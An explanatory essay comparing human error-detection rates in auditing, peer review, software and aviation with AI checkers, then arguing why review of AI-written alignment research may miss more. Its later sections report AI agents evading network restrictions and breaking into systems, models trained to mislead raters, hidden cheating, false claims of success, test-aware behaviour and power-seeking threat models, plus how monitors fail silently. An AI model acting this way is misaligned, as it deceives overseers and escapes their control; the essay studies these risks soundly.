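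### Reasonable assurance in financial audit

Financial auditing standards explicitly allow for misses. A company's external auditor gives an opinion on whether its accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or fraud large enough to influence people who rely on the accounts. International standards require "reasonable assurance", defined as a high but not absolute level. Auditors examine samples instead of every transaction, and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. According to the standards, auditors are more likely to miss fraud than honest error, because people who commit fraud may forge documents, lie and work together to hide it.

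External auditors uncover few of the frauds that come to light. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collected 1,921 cases of fraud by employees, managers and owners for its 2024 report. Tips exposed 43% of them and external audits 3%, even though more than four in five of the organisations had external audits of their accounts. Many of these frauds were probably too small to affect the accounts materially, so an audit would not be designed to find them. In a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) credited auditors with exposing about 10%.

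Both percentages are shares of discovered frauds, not of all frauds, so neither is a detection rate. To estimate the total number, including undiscovered ones, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms. Andersen's former clients had to hire new auditors and came under much closer scrutiny. Suppose, using invented figures, that this scrutiny exposed existing frauds at 3% of those companies, while ordinary scrutiny exposed them at 1% of others. If fraud was equally common in both groups, ordinary scrutiny was finding at most a third of it.

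The researchers' estimate from the real data was also a third. It holds only if Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies. It also includes frauds exposed by anyone, including employees, journalists and regulators, so the auditors' own rate must be lower.

### AI systems that search papers for errors

Since 2025, researchers have tested AI systems on the same kind of work. They often report precision, the share of a checker's flags that point to real errors, as well as the detection rate. A checker with low precision can waste more time than it saves, because somebody has to investigate every false alarm.

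*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025), an early benchmark, tested ten models on 83 papers containing 91 errors. The papers' own authors had acknowledged all of these errors, and each was serious enough for a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found only 21.1% of them, and 6.1% of the problems it flagged matched an error on the list. The models rarely found the same error in repeated runs. With four attempts per paper, o3 found 37.8% of all the errors and 62.6% of those in equations and proofs.

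The precision figure may be too low, because Son and colleagues counted every flag that did not match their list as false. They thought the models were very unlikely to have found real errors missing from the list, but later work on AI papers gives some reason to doubt this. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 in which one copy of the model looks for objective mistakes and a second tries to remove false alarms. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper in 2,500 papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. The researchers examined 316 of these flags themselves and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%.

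To measure the detection rate, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both percentages hold for the whole collection, each published paper contains, on average, about 3.9 real mistakes that the checker caught and another 2.6 that it missed. This is a rough estimate, because the flags they examined all came from papers with at least one potentially serious flag. Most of the mistakes were minor, such as a typo in a formula, but the checker flagged a potentially serious one in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue.

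Peer reviewers had approved all of these papers. Their detection rate is unknown because nobody counted the mistakes they found and authors corrected before publication. Conference reviewers are also unlikely to look for every wrong cross-reference.

Newer systems do better than o3 on some of the same material. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) selected 29 equation and proof errors from Son's collection and reports that a single request to an AI model found more than half of them, while Google's full multi-stage tool found nearly all. Google was testing its own product on a small sample. Son and colleagues had also chosen recent papers so that models were unlikely to have seen them in training, but that precaution weakens as newer models are trained on later text. Some outside evidence suggests that the tool is useful. Qazinform's *AI uncovers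 decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes a survey of 733 researchers who had submitted work to a machine-learning conference, in which 35% said the tool had found errors in their manuscripts.

Different AI systems also miss different errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several models and two commercial tools. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would also accumulate when several systems' flags are combined.

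*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured false alarms by giving AI reviewers papers with no planted errors and asking a panel to judge their flags. For most systems, the panel judged fewer than 10% of the flags clearly false, though three systems had rates between 11.5% and 22.7% on machine-learning papers. This percentage can rise even when a system raises fewer false alarms. A more structured prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false flags on those papers from 12 to nine, but it also reduced total flags from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%.

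Weaker models can be almost useless for this task. The three open models in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) flagged "clear errors" in most of the published articles they read, and one flagged them in almost all. Given what Bianchi and colleagues found, the verdict may often be true, but it can't help an editor decide which papers to investigate. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the older model Pixtral-Large found 14% of 145 verified errors from the text alone, and 25% when the prompt told it to verify the paper's claims. The developers in Braz's experiment also found more when told what to look for.

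A 2026 preprint tested 15 language models on the planted errors that Schroter's 2008 study had given to human reviewers, according to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, found 99%, as Гоменюк reported in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (2026), on a Russian science news site. Geekweek puts the human reviewers' rate at 27%. But the reviewers were asked to assess a paper for an editor, not to list every error, so a reviewer who had found two fatal flaws could reasonably stop and recommend rejection. The gap is large enough that the models may well be better at finding errors of this kind, but the experiment doesn't show how many a person would find if asked to list them all.

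### The fields compared

| What was checked | Who checked it | Detection rate | How the number of flaws was known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical paper with 8 weaknesses | 221 reviewers (Godlee) | 25% | Planted |
| Fictitious trial report with 10 major errors | 203 reviewers (Baxt) | About 33% | Planted |
| Three medical papers, each with 9 major errors | 418 to 522 reviewers per paper (Schroter and colleagues) | 29% to 33% | Planted |
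| Published trial report | 260 readers (Cole and colleagues) | 4.7% | Long analysis, plus the readers' own finds |
| 100 trial reports | One scientist, on average | 46% at most | Pooled finds of four scientists |
| Insurance program | Inspection team (Fagan) | 82% | Errors found by inspection, testing and six months' use |
| Short program with 15 errors | Professional programmers (Myers) | About 33% | Known beforehand |
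| Web application with 7 vulnerabilities | 30 developers (Edmundson) | About 33% | Known beforehand |
| Mathematical papers | Journal referees | Unknown | Nobody has a count |
| Large companies' conduct | Auditors, employees, press and regulators together | About 33% of frauds | Estimated from Andersen's collapse |
| 83 papers with 91 errors | o3, 2025 (Son and colleagues) | 21% | Authors' admissions |
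| Five AI papers with 90 errors | GPT-5 checker, 2025 (Bianchi and colleagues) | 60% | Planted |
| Ten psychology papers with 100 errors | Best single AI system, 2026 (Litvak) | 71% | Planted |

The objection's premise holds in every field where somebody has measured: human checkers missed between a fifth and nearly all of the flaws. But the range is so wide that "as good as people" has no fixed meaning. A system that found half of all flaws would do much better than a medical reviewer and much worse than Fagan's team. The figure of about a third recurs, probably by coincidence, since the rows describe different tasks and the experimenters chose how hard their errors would be to find.

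Most rows also describe one person working alone, but journals normally use two or three reviewers and an editor. If three reviewers each found 30% of errors independently, together they would find about 66% (1 − 0.7³). Real reviewers would probably find fewer, because they tend to notice the same obvious errors.

### Planted errors, natural errors and harm

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. An experimenter needs errors that everyone will agree are wrong, which tends to exclude subtle or disputed ones. Authors also usually remove obvious mistakes before they submit a paper. But a natural error can leave several clues, such as a result that doesn't fit with the rest of the paper, while a planted one may alter a single sentence. Litvak says that nobody knows how the errors in the psychology test compare with those in real papers. The low rate in Cole's study doesn't settle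 the question, because its readers were looking for a different kind of error from the ones that Godlee and Schroter planted.

A detection rate also counts every error equally unless the researchers separate errors by severity, and severity is a matter of judgement. Bianchi and colleagues rated 86 of their 263 confirmed mistakes as potentially serious and their checker rated 76, but only 62 were on both lists. Cole and colleagues could not agree among themselves on which discrepancies were the worst.

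An error can still do harm after it is found if nobody acts on it. The journal that published the stem-cell paper knew about its discrepancies and had its statistics reviewed again, but left the paper in place without telling readers about the discrepancies. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a search of 2.5 million papers that found nearly 3,000 with fabricated references. Journals had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of those papers, none because of the fabricated references.

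Sometimes people notice a warning sign without understanding it. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that control requires someone who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it and intervene while that can still change the outcome. They describe how AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions between May and July 2026, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another firm, Hugging Face. Engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

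## Why incomplete scrutiny has often been enough

Reviewers miss a large share of flaws, yet most bridges stay up and most medicines do more good than harm. Much of the protection against missed flaws comes after the review. A scientist who builds on a mistaken result may discover the mistake. Manufacturers try a new product on a small scale before selling it widely, then collect reports of faults and recall the product if the faults are serious.

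These safeguards do not change the reviewers' miss rate, but they reduce the harm that each missed flaw causes. If a flaw does steady damage,

**harm per missed flaw = harm per day × days until someone corrects it**

Suppose a reviewer overlooks a billing error that costs a company $1,000 a day. The loss is $3,000 if a customer complains and a programmer fixes the error after three days, but about $1.1 million if nobody notices for three years.

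How long a flaw survives depends largely on whether it shows. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice during normal work, from hidden ones, which they do not. A driver soon notices a flat tyre but may not discover a flat spare until she needs it. Emergency equipment is especially prone to hidden failures because nobody uses it on an ordinary day. A refinery can run for months with a stuck safety valve, until a furnace malfunctions and the valve fails to cut off the fuel. Monitors on AI systems have the same weakness, since months without an alarm could mean that nothing has gone wrong or that the monitor does not work.

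Small trials can reveal a hidden flaw while few people are at risk, but they work best for common problems. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 26% chance of including even one such case. Once a million people take the drug, it will harm about 100 of them, and doctors may begin to see a pattern. Regulators can then withdraw the drug, but some patients will already have been harmed.

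### Several checks at once

A second review can catch what the first one missed. If two reviewers each miss 40% of flaws and their misses are independent, both will miss 16% of them (0.4 × 0.4).

Now suppose that 20% of flaws are invisible to both reviewers, perhaps because they have the same training or rely on the same misleading document. Each reviewer also misses a quarter of the remaining 80%, or another 20%, so either one alone still misses 40%. But together they miss 25%, which is all of the invisible flaws plus one sixteenth of the rest.

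| Number of reviews | Missed if reviews are independent | Missed if 20% of flaws are invisible to every reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 21.3% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 20.0% |

A flaw that several checks miss for the same reason is a common-cause miss. In this example, more reviews of the same kind cannot bring the joint miss rate below 20%, but a different kind of check can. Suppose the company adds a test that is equally likely to find any flaw, whether or not the reviewers could have seen it. Even if the test misses 70% of flaws, it would reduce the joint miss rate from 25% to 17.5%.

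Separate teams do not guarantee independent mistakes, because programmers who never speak to each other can still get the same difficult case wrong. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program, all written to the same specification. Each version was run on a million inputs, and the average version failed on 0.07% of them. If failures were independent, two average versions would both fail on about one input in two million. The versions failed together much more often than that.

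### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation is a strong example of safety achieved with imperfect checks. The usual target is no more than about one catastrophic failure of a critical aircraft system per billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that this means engineers should not expect the failure to happen even once in the combined lifetime of all aircraft of that type. In addition, no single fault may cause a catastrophe.

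Testing alone cannot show that a system meets this target, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli consider an even stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. One copy of a system that just met this requirement would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. One failure would also not be enough for a reliable estimate.

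Fixing bugs during testing helps less than one might hope. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first bug fix and on less than 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target and wait about 340,000 years for the last one to cause a failure, because the remaining bugs are those that cause failures least often.

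Engineers can also combine several less reliable components so that one takes over when another fails. Suppose three versions of a program vote on each output, and each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail at the same moment about three times in ten billion hours. But suppose they fail together once in ten million hours, more than 300 times as often. Engineers who ran the system for a century would probably never see a joint failure. According to Butler and Finelli, experiments can reveal that versions are not independent, but no practical experiment can confirm that they are independent enough to meet the target.

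Littlewood and Strigini (1993) likewise found in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the reliability people require of critical software often exceeds what engineers can demonstrate. A system could still meet the target even if no one could prove it beforehand.

### Why airliners are safe anyway

John Downer, who studies technology and regulation at the University of Bristol, calls this the aviation paradox. Regulators officially assess a new airliner by testing its components and calculating how reliable they will be together. Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that no test or model matches reality closely enough to support a one-in-a-billion claim. For example, to check that an engine can survive hitting birds, engineers run it at full power and fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon. Experts still disagree about which birds to use,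 how many to fire and how fast. A second engine provides less protection than a simple calculation suggests, because birds fly in flocks and may hit both engines.

Even so, airliners have flown enough hours to show that most of the predictions were about right. Downer argues that this is because the predictions really rest on experience with earlier aircraft. Manufacturers change their designs so little that regulators can look at how previous models performed, check that the changes will do no harm, and expect similar reliability.

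Aircraft manufacturers delay useful changes to keep designs stable. Electronic flight controls and new composite materials were expected to save weight and fuel, but manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used them for decades. The industry also investigates its failures thoroughly, sometimes searching the ocean floor for years to find out why a plane crashed. After two De Havilland Comets were lost in 1953 and 1954, investigators discovered that stress at the corners of the rectangular windows was cracking the metal, a problem that pressure tests had not revealed. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since, and the lesson still applies because later designs are so similar.

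Concorde, the supersonic airliner, shows what can happen without a stable design. Its wings, alloys and cruising height were new to civil aviation. It had only one fatal crash in 27 years, but only 14 of the planes entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights. Downer calculates that this made Concorde roughly ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. One crash in so few flights is a weak basis for an exact rate, but it does not support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

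Nuclear reactors have the same problem. Downer points out that even if all of the roughly 400 reactors operating in 2011 had run without an accident since the beginning of the nuclear age, their combined record would have been about ten times too short to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require. Reactor designs also vary so much that experience with one is limited evidence about another. Nuclear regulators therefore have to rely on tests and models, whereas aviation regulators only appear to.

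Downer's account partly supports the critics of perfectionism. Aviation became very safe even though its checks missed dangerous flaws. But some of the lessons came from accidents that killed passengers on early jets, and the benefits depended on keeping later designs similar. Bloomfield and Rushby give more credit to disciplined engineering. They report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to check that its systems met their safety requirements, even though engineers mainly use code review, automated analysis and testing. The fatal mistakes were in the requirements, which failed to address some hazard.

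### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 had been flying since the 1960s when the company began work on the MAX, an updated version with larger engines. According to a case study from the University of Michigan's Ford School, the approval process was more relaxed for existing technology and assumed that new 737s were largely the same as earlier ones. But the larger engines had to sit further forward on the wings, which sometimes made the plane's nose pitch up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down when necessary.

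MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and again in March 2019, a false reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the plane crashed. The crashes killed 346 people. Bloomfield and Rushby call the crashes an egregious example of bad safety requirements, because Boeing had not dealt with the likelihood and danger of a single faulty sensor. The 737's long service record was not evidence that MCAS was safe, since earlier models did not have it.

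A regulator can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a minor modification, but no rule can define the exact boundary between them. Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, argues that the system therefore depends on manufacturers who use good judgement even when it costs them money. *The 737 MAX disaster as an organizational failure* (2019) lists signs that Boeing had stopped doing so, including engineers with too little power and managers who put cost and speed ahead of safety. Such pressure is also a common cause of failure across safeguards, because it can weaken every check inside a company at once.

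The outside check was not independent either, because the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted it had misled the FAA about how MCAS worked. Reviewers who rely on a company's description of its product will share any mistake in that description. The pilots might have been a final safeguard, but most did not know MCAS existed.

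After the first crash exposed the danger, Boeing and the FAA issued instructions to pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came less than five months after the first. Regulators around the world then grounded the fleet, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again for 20 months.

A fault was easier to correct in January 2024, after a panel broke away from a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, and inspectors reportedly found badly bolted panels on other planes before any more came off. Downer still considers the incident a worrying sign, because making sure bolts are secure is among the easiest parts of building a reliable aircraft.

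### When people can afford to miss flaws

These cases suggest that missing some flaws is tolerable under four conditions. The flaws must surface, preferably in minor incidents. The harm from any one failure must be limited enough that people can still learn from it. Someone must be able to correct the flaw or withdraw the product. The checks must also fail for different reasons.

A strength in one respect can make up for a weakness in another. Kapranov and Voevodsky's false theorem survived for years, but a mistake in pure mathematics rarely hurts anyone. A flaw in an aircraft that went uncorrected for as long would be far more serious. Bounded harm is the hardest condition to replace, because reporting and recall begin only after something has gone wrong. If the first failure could be an irreversible catastrophe, protection has to come from checks that work before it happens.

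### The dispute over AI

Developers can try to create these conditions by releasing AI gradually. They can give a model to a small group of users, fix the problems that appear and withdraw the model if necessary. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued that AI developers will succeed if they adopt the safety practices of other engineering professions. He called for detailed specifications of how AI should behave and how much error is acceptable, in posts from 2021 and 2022 that Steven Byrnes (2026) quotes in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* A commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that much of the safety work on current chatbots already consists of writing such specifications.

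AI systems also accumulate operating experience much faster than reactors do. A chatbot that answers 100 million questions a day reaches a billion in ten days, so its developer can measure quite rare failures if users or monitors recognise them. But developers often replace their models, and retraining can change behaviour in unexpected ways. AI therefore resembles ordinary airliners in how much it is used, but may be closer to Concorde in how much each design differs from the last.

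Byrnes doubts that experience with earlier systems will be enough. He used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. Nobody could rehearse the flight, yet the sensor worked the first time. Byrnes attributes such successes to deep understanding. The engineers knew what the device had to do and in what conditions, and their models predicted its performance from the properties of its parts. They compared those predictions with detailed measurements to find what the models had left out. If a bridge carries its test load but bends twice as far as predicted, its designers have still misunderstood something.

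One successful sensor is good evidence that engineers can get a new device to work without a trial run, but not that they can achieve one failure in a billion hours. Byrnes's more important claim is that AI developers have no comparable understanding of their systems. He is particularly worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could, for instance, found and run a company as innovative as Amazon. Nobody could fully specify that job, because it would involve inventing products and methods.

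He also doubts that gradual progress would solve the problem. At some point, AI systems will have their first real opportunity to seize power irreversibly, and no safe test can fully reproduce that situation. He compares this to the fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Exploding bombs a tenth and then a fifth as powerful would not show that the full-sized bomb was safe.

The comparison assumes that the danger appears suddenly. If AI systems misbehave in small, visible ways before they can do so catastrophically, gradual release could warn developers. The former ExxonMobil engineer writing for MIRI explains how developers might lose that warning. If a model deceives them in a simulated situation designed to tempt it, they learn something important. But if they then train it to pass such tests, they may teach it to hide its deception better.

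Some of Byrnes's readers proposed less ambitious uses of reliability engineering. One suggested making a model 99.99% reliable at a narrow task, such as resisting a certain type of attack. Byrnes replied that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. Another reader observed that a data centre would run many AIs, so engineers could build a dependable system even if a few AIs misbehaved. That approach would work much less well if copies of the same model tended to fail together.

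Bloomfield and Rushby agree that developers do not understand their models well enough to predict their behaviour. They conclude that engineers should treat AI as an untrusted component and check it from outside. For example, engineers can keep a reactor within safe limits by measuring a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, without modelling everything that happens in the core. A simple program that enforces those limits is much easier to verify than a large AI model.

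This approach depends on being able to say which actions are safe. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this is hard for general-purpose AI that writes software or does research, where people may recognise a good result only when they see it. They consider AGI a remote prospect and want policymakers to focus on more immediate harms, but they also say that an existential threat would require massive assurance even if it were unlikely. Their method therefore gives stronger grounds for tolerating mistakes from an AI that controls a chemical plant within fixed limits than from one that does research with unrestricted internet access.

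## Where the comparison with human work breaks down for AI

Reviewers' record with human work is a guide to how they will do with AI work only if the flaws are similar in kind and number, and if people can still fix the ones reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, doubt that any of these conditions holds when AI does alignment research. Their paper is the fullest answer so far to the argument that human research has errors too.

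Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with research that estimates how likely the next AI system is to scheme. Some of this work is easy to check, such as whether a program runs. But someone also has to judge what an experiment on a small model implies for a much more capable one, and how much evidence ten overlapping experiments provide together. There is no clear criterion for answering such questions. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement about them is systematically flawed, so some errors will get past review whoever does the research.

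The paper gives five reasons to expect that errors will be harder to spot when the researcher is an AI. Developers train AI systems to win approval, the systems make unfamiliar mistakes, their errors are correlated, they produce a great deal of work, and they may rely on arguments that people cannot evaluate. The paper argues for these reasons but does not measure them. It concludes only that AI alignment research could contain more errors after human review than equivalent human research.

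### Training for approval

Developers train models partly on human ratings, so a model learns to produce work that raters approve of. This makes the work more correct when raters can tell whether it is correct, but otherwise the training also rewards mistakes that look right, and the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

Suppose a model's work contains 100 flaws, of which 80 are visible and 20 are subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the visible flaws and 20% of the subtle ones, so they find 76 and miss 24. The developer then trains the model on the reviewers' verdicts. The table compares two possible results, assuming reviewers still catch the same share of each kind of flaw.

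| Case | Visible flaws | Subtle flaws | Found | Missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 76 | 24 | 76% |
| Training removes the 72 visible flaws that reviewers caught | 8 | 20 | 11 | 17 | 40% |
| Training removes 36 of those flaws and makes the other 36 subtle | 8 | 56 | 18 | 46 | 29% |

Either way, reviewers find far fewer flaws than before and may well conclude that the work has improved. They are right if training removed all 72 flaws, but if it disguised half of them, reviewers now miss almost twice as many as they did at the start. Disguising more than nine of the 72 is enough to make reviewers miss more than before. The detection rate falls whether training removed the flaws or disguised half of them, so even if somebody could measure it, it would not show which had happened.

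Training can disguise a model's flaws without removing them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human feedback and gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The models became better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming problems. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) on models that cheated at their tasks and stated their intention to cheat in their written reasoning. Penalising these statements hid the cheating without stopping it.

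Raters also rely on poor clues. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews studies in which people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and preferred models that flattered them.

But these results do not show that errors are disguised more than they are removed in alignment research, where experts would spend far longer than a few minutes on an important paper. Human researchers also write to please referees and funders, so AI differs from them in degree. And many of the errors AI systems make today are not well hidden. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. They say many such errors are still relatively easy to catch, though the claim that they will become harder to catch is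 a prediction.

### Unfamiliar mistakes

Experienced reviewers look for the mistakes their colleagues tend to make, but AI systems may make different ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The model under test could see the file name, realise it was being tested and behave well. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake, so a reviewer might not think to check for it, although anyone who noticed it could fix it in seconds. The model might also detect the test in a less obvious way, since models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues.

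The file name is a hypothetical case, but AI systems do make some errors that few people would. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that call nonexistent software tools or misreport what a real tool returned. It is less clear that such errors are harder to find overall. Some are odd enough to stand out, and reviewers can learn to look for the rest, though they may have to learn again when a new model replaces the old one.

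### Errors in common

Ten research papers that all suggest a new system is safe are much weaker evidence if they share the same theory of how AI systems behave. Suppose the odds of scheming were even before the research, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. If the ten results are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1 (2¹⁰), and the chance of scheming is about 0.1%. If all ten papers instead depend on the same theory, so that they are right or wrong together, they count as one paper. The odds against scheming are then only 2 to 1, and the chance of scheming is about 33%.

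The error in this example comes from adding up the papers as if they were independent, and it can occur even if no individual paper contains a mistake. A company would similarly overrate its checks if it forgot that its reviewers shared a blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues add that a dependence can appear suddenly. If a new system learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it could not do so fails at once. Errors also spread when AI researchers invent the measures of safety that later research tries to improve, because a flaw in a measure affects all the research that relies on it.

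There is direct evidence that AI systems share errors. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a question wrong on one public leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Copies of a single model have even more in common, since they share all their weights. But the AI reviewers in Litvak's test did not all miss the same errors, since together they found many more than the best one did alone.

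People share assumptions too. Bowkis and colleagues show how a whole field can be wrong with the example of nineteenth-century physicists, most of whom believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They also name the shared biases of human reviewers as a source of correlation. They claim that AI adds to this existing correlation, and that claim does not depend on the more pessimistic parts of their argument. How much AI adds will depend on whether developers use one model for everything.

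### More work than people can read

Suppose human researchers produce work with 100 flaws and reviewers catch 60% of them, so 40 remain. An AI system then produces fifty times as much work at a tenth of the flaw rate, which makes 500 flaws. Even if reviewers improve and catch 80% of these, 100 remain.

The AI's work contains fewer flaws per page, and reviewers catch a larger share of them. Somebody who uses only one fiftieth of the work faces two undetected flaws instead of 40. But a developer that puts all of it into a powerful system has two and a half times as many undetected flaws as before. Reviewers would have to catch 92% of the flaws to bring the number back to 40.

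It is also optimistic to assume that they can catch 80% of the flaws while reading fifty times as much. If they had time to read only a tenth of the work and caught 80% of the flaws there, 460 flaws would remain.

The best measurements of how AI affects human review come from ordinary software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before they take effect. The company did not reach the goal until the tenth month. By then AI had written about 90% of the changes.

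| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of people reviewing | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of changes had tripled and the share without human review had risen from 11% to 32%, so the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved most of the extra changes without comment. The median change had also grown, from 35 lines to 61.

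This did not lead to an obvious fall in quality. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. An AI-written change was as likely to get a human review as one of the same size that the same developer wrote without AI in the same month, and it took about 20% longer to pass.

Critics of perfectionism can fairly cite these results, since the company replaced much of its human checking with AI checking and its software did not visibly get worse. But the study measured how many changes people reviewed, not what share of the flaws they caught. Someone has to notice that a change was bad before it is undone, so the figures are weak evidence about hidden dangers. He and colleagues also say that they cannot rule out some loss of quality, and that the company, which put no limit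 on spending on AI tools, was an unusually favourable case.

Studies of public software projects report similar review coverage but agree less about how thorough the reviews are. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of accepted AI-assisted changes received no review or comment from anyone other than the person who made them. Contributors who owned little of the code got such changes accepted faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, the reverse of the pattern for purely human work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI code than with human code, but He and colleagues found no difference. It seems that AI code often gets no human attention, but that reviewers who do look at it can be quite thorough.

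The pressure is probably greater at the leading AI companies. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam said that he barely looks at raw code any more. A colleague who posts under the name roon wrote that staff have little choice but to ask a second copy of the model to read what the first one wrote. He added that people were still reading the code a model generation or so earlier. These individual remarks don't establish how much code anyone at OpenAI reviews.

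The reviewers may also get worse. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for when users stop paying attention to an AI agent's repeated requests for permission. They also describe experienced programmers who assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Over time, people who rarely do a task themselves can lose the skill to judge it. *Comprehension Audits* cites a randomised experiment in which programmers who learned a new tool with AI help understood it less well and were worse at finding bugs, without being significantly faster on average.

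If this happens widely, the human standard will decline, and an AI reviewer could then match people without improving. As a remedy, *Comprehension Audits* proposes that independent auditors pick a piece of research and question the people responsible, who must explain it without AI help. If they can't, they must stop work on it until they can. The auditors need only a sample, so the volume of output matters less. However, a team can understand its work thoroughly and still have overlooked a flaw.

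### Arguments that people cannot evaluate

A safety argument for a system far more capable than people might use concepts that no human reviewer understands. Bowkis and colleagues suggest it could also depend on patterns an AI has learned from more data than anyone could read. A reviewer could not find the errors in such an argument, even with unlimited time. This is the most speculative of the five reasons because it concerns research that does not yet exist.

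Referees have faced work they could not fully check before, such as Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which was later verified with proof assistants. But no proof assistant can verify an argument that an AI system will behave well in the world, because such an argument depends on evidence and judgement as well as logic.

*Automation collapse*, an essay on automated safety research, points out that testing an AI's result instead of checking its argument only moves the problem to the tests. Suppose an AI invents a new way to train safe systems, and people examine only how the trained systems behave in experiments. Somebody first has to show that the experiments would expose an unsafe system if the AI produced one. If people make that case themselves, they need as strong an argument as they would for a safety method of their own design. If the AI makes it, they still have to check the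 AI's reasoning.

That reasoning might be hard to check even when it is about familiar things. The essay asks whether an AI will sometimes know that an argument contains a mistake but be unable to point to it in a way a person can confirm. It also describes how an AI could produce misleading evidence of danger by searching through rewordings of a harmless request until one makes a sound model misbehave. To dismiss the result, reviewers would need to know in detail how the AI found it.

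### Mistakes that surface too late

Science can tolerate many errors because later work corrects them. For example, Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory led physicists to give up the aether. Bowkis and colleagues note that this process works well in physics, where people can test most ideas, but less well in psychology, where they often can't.

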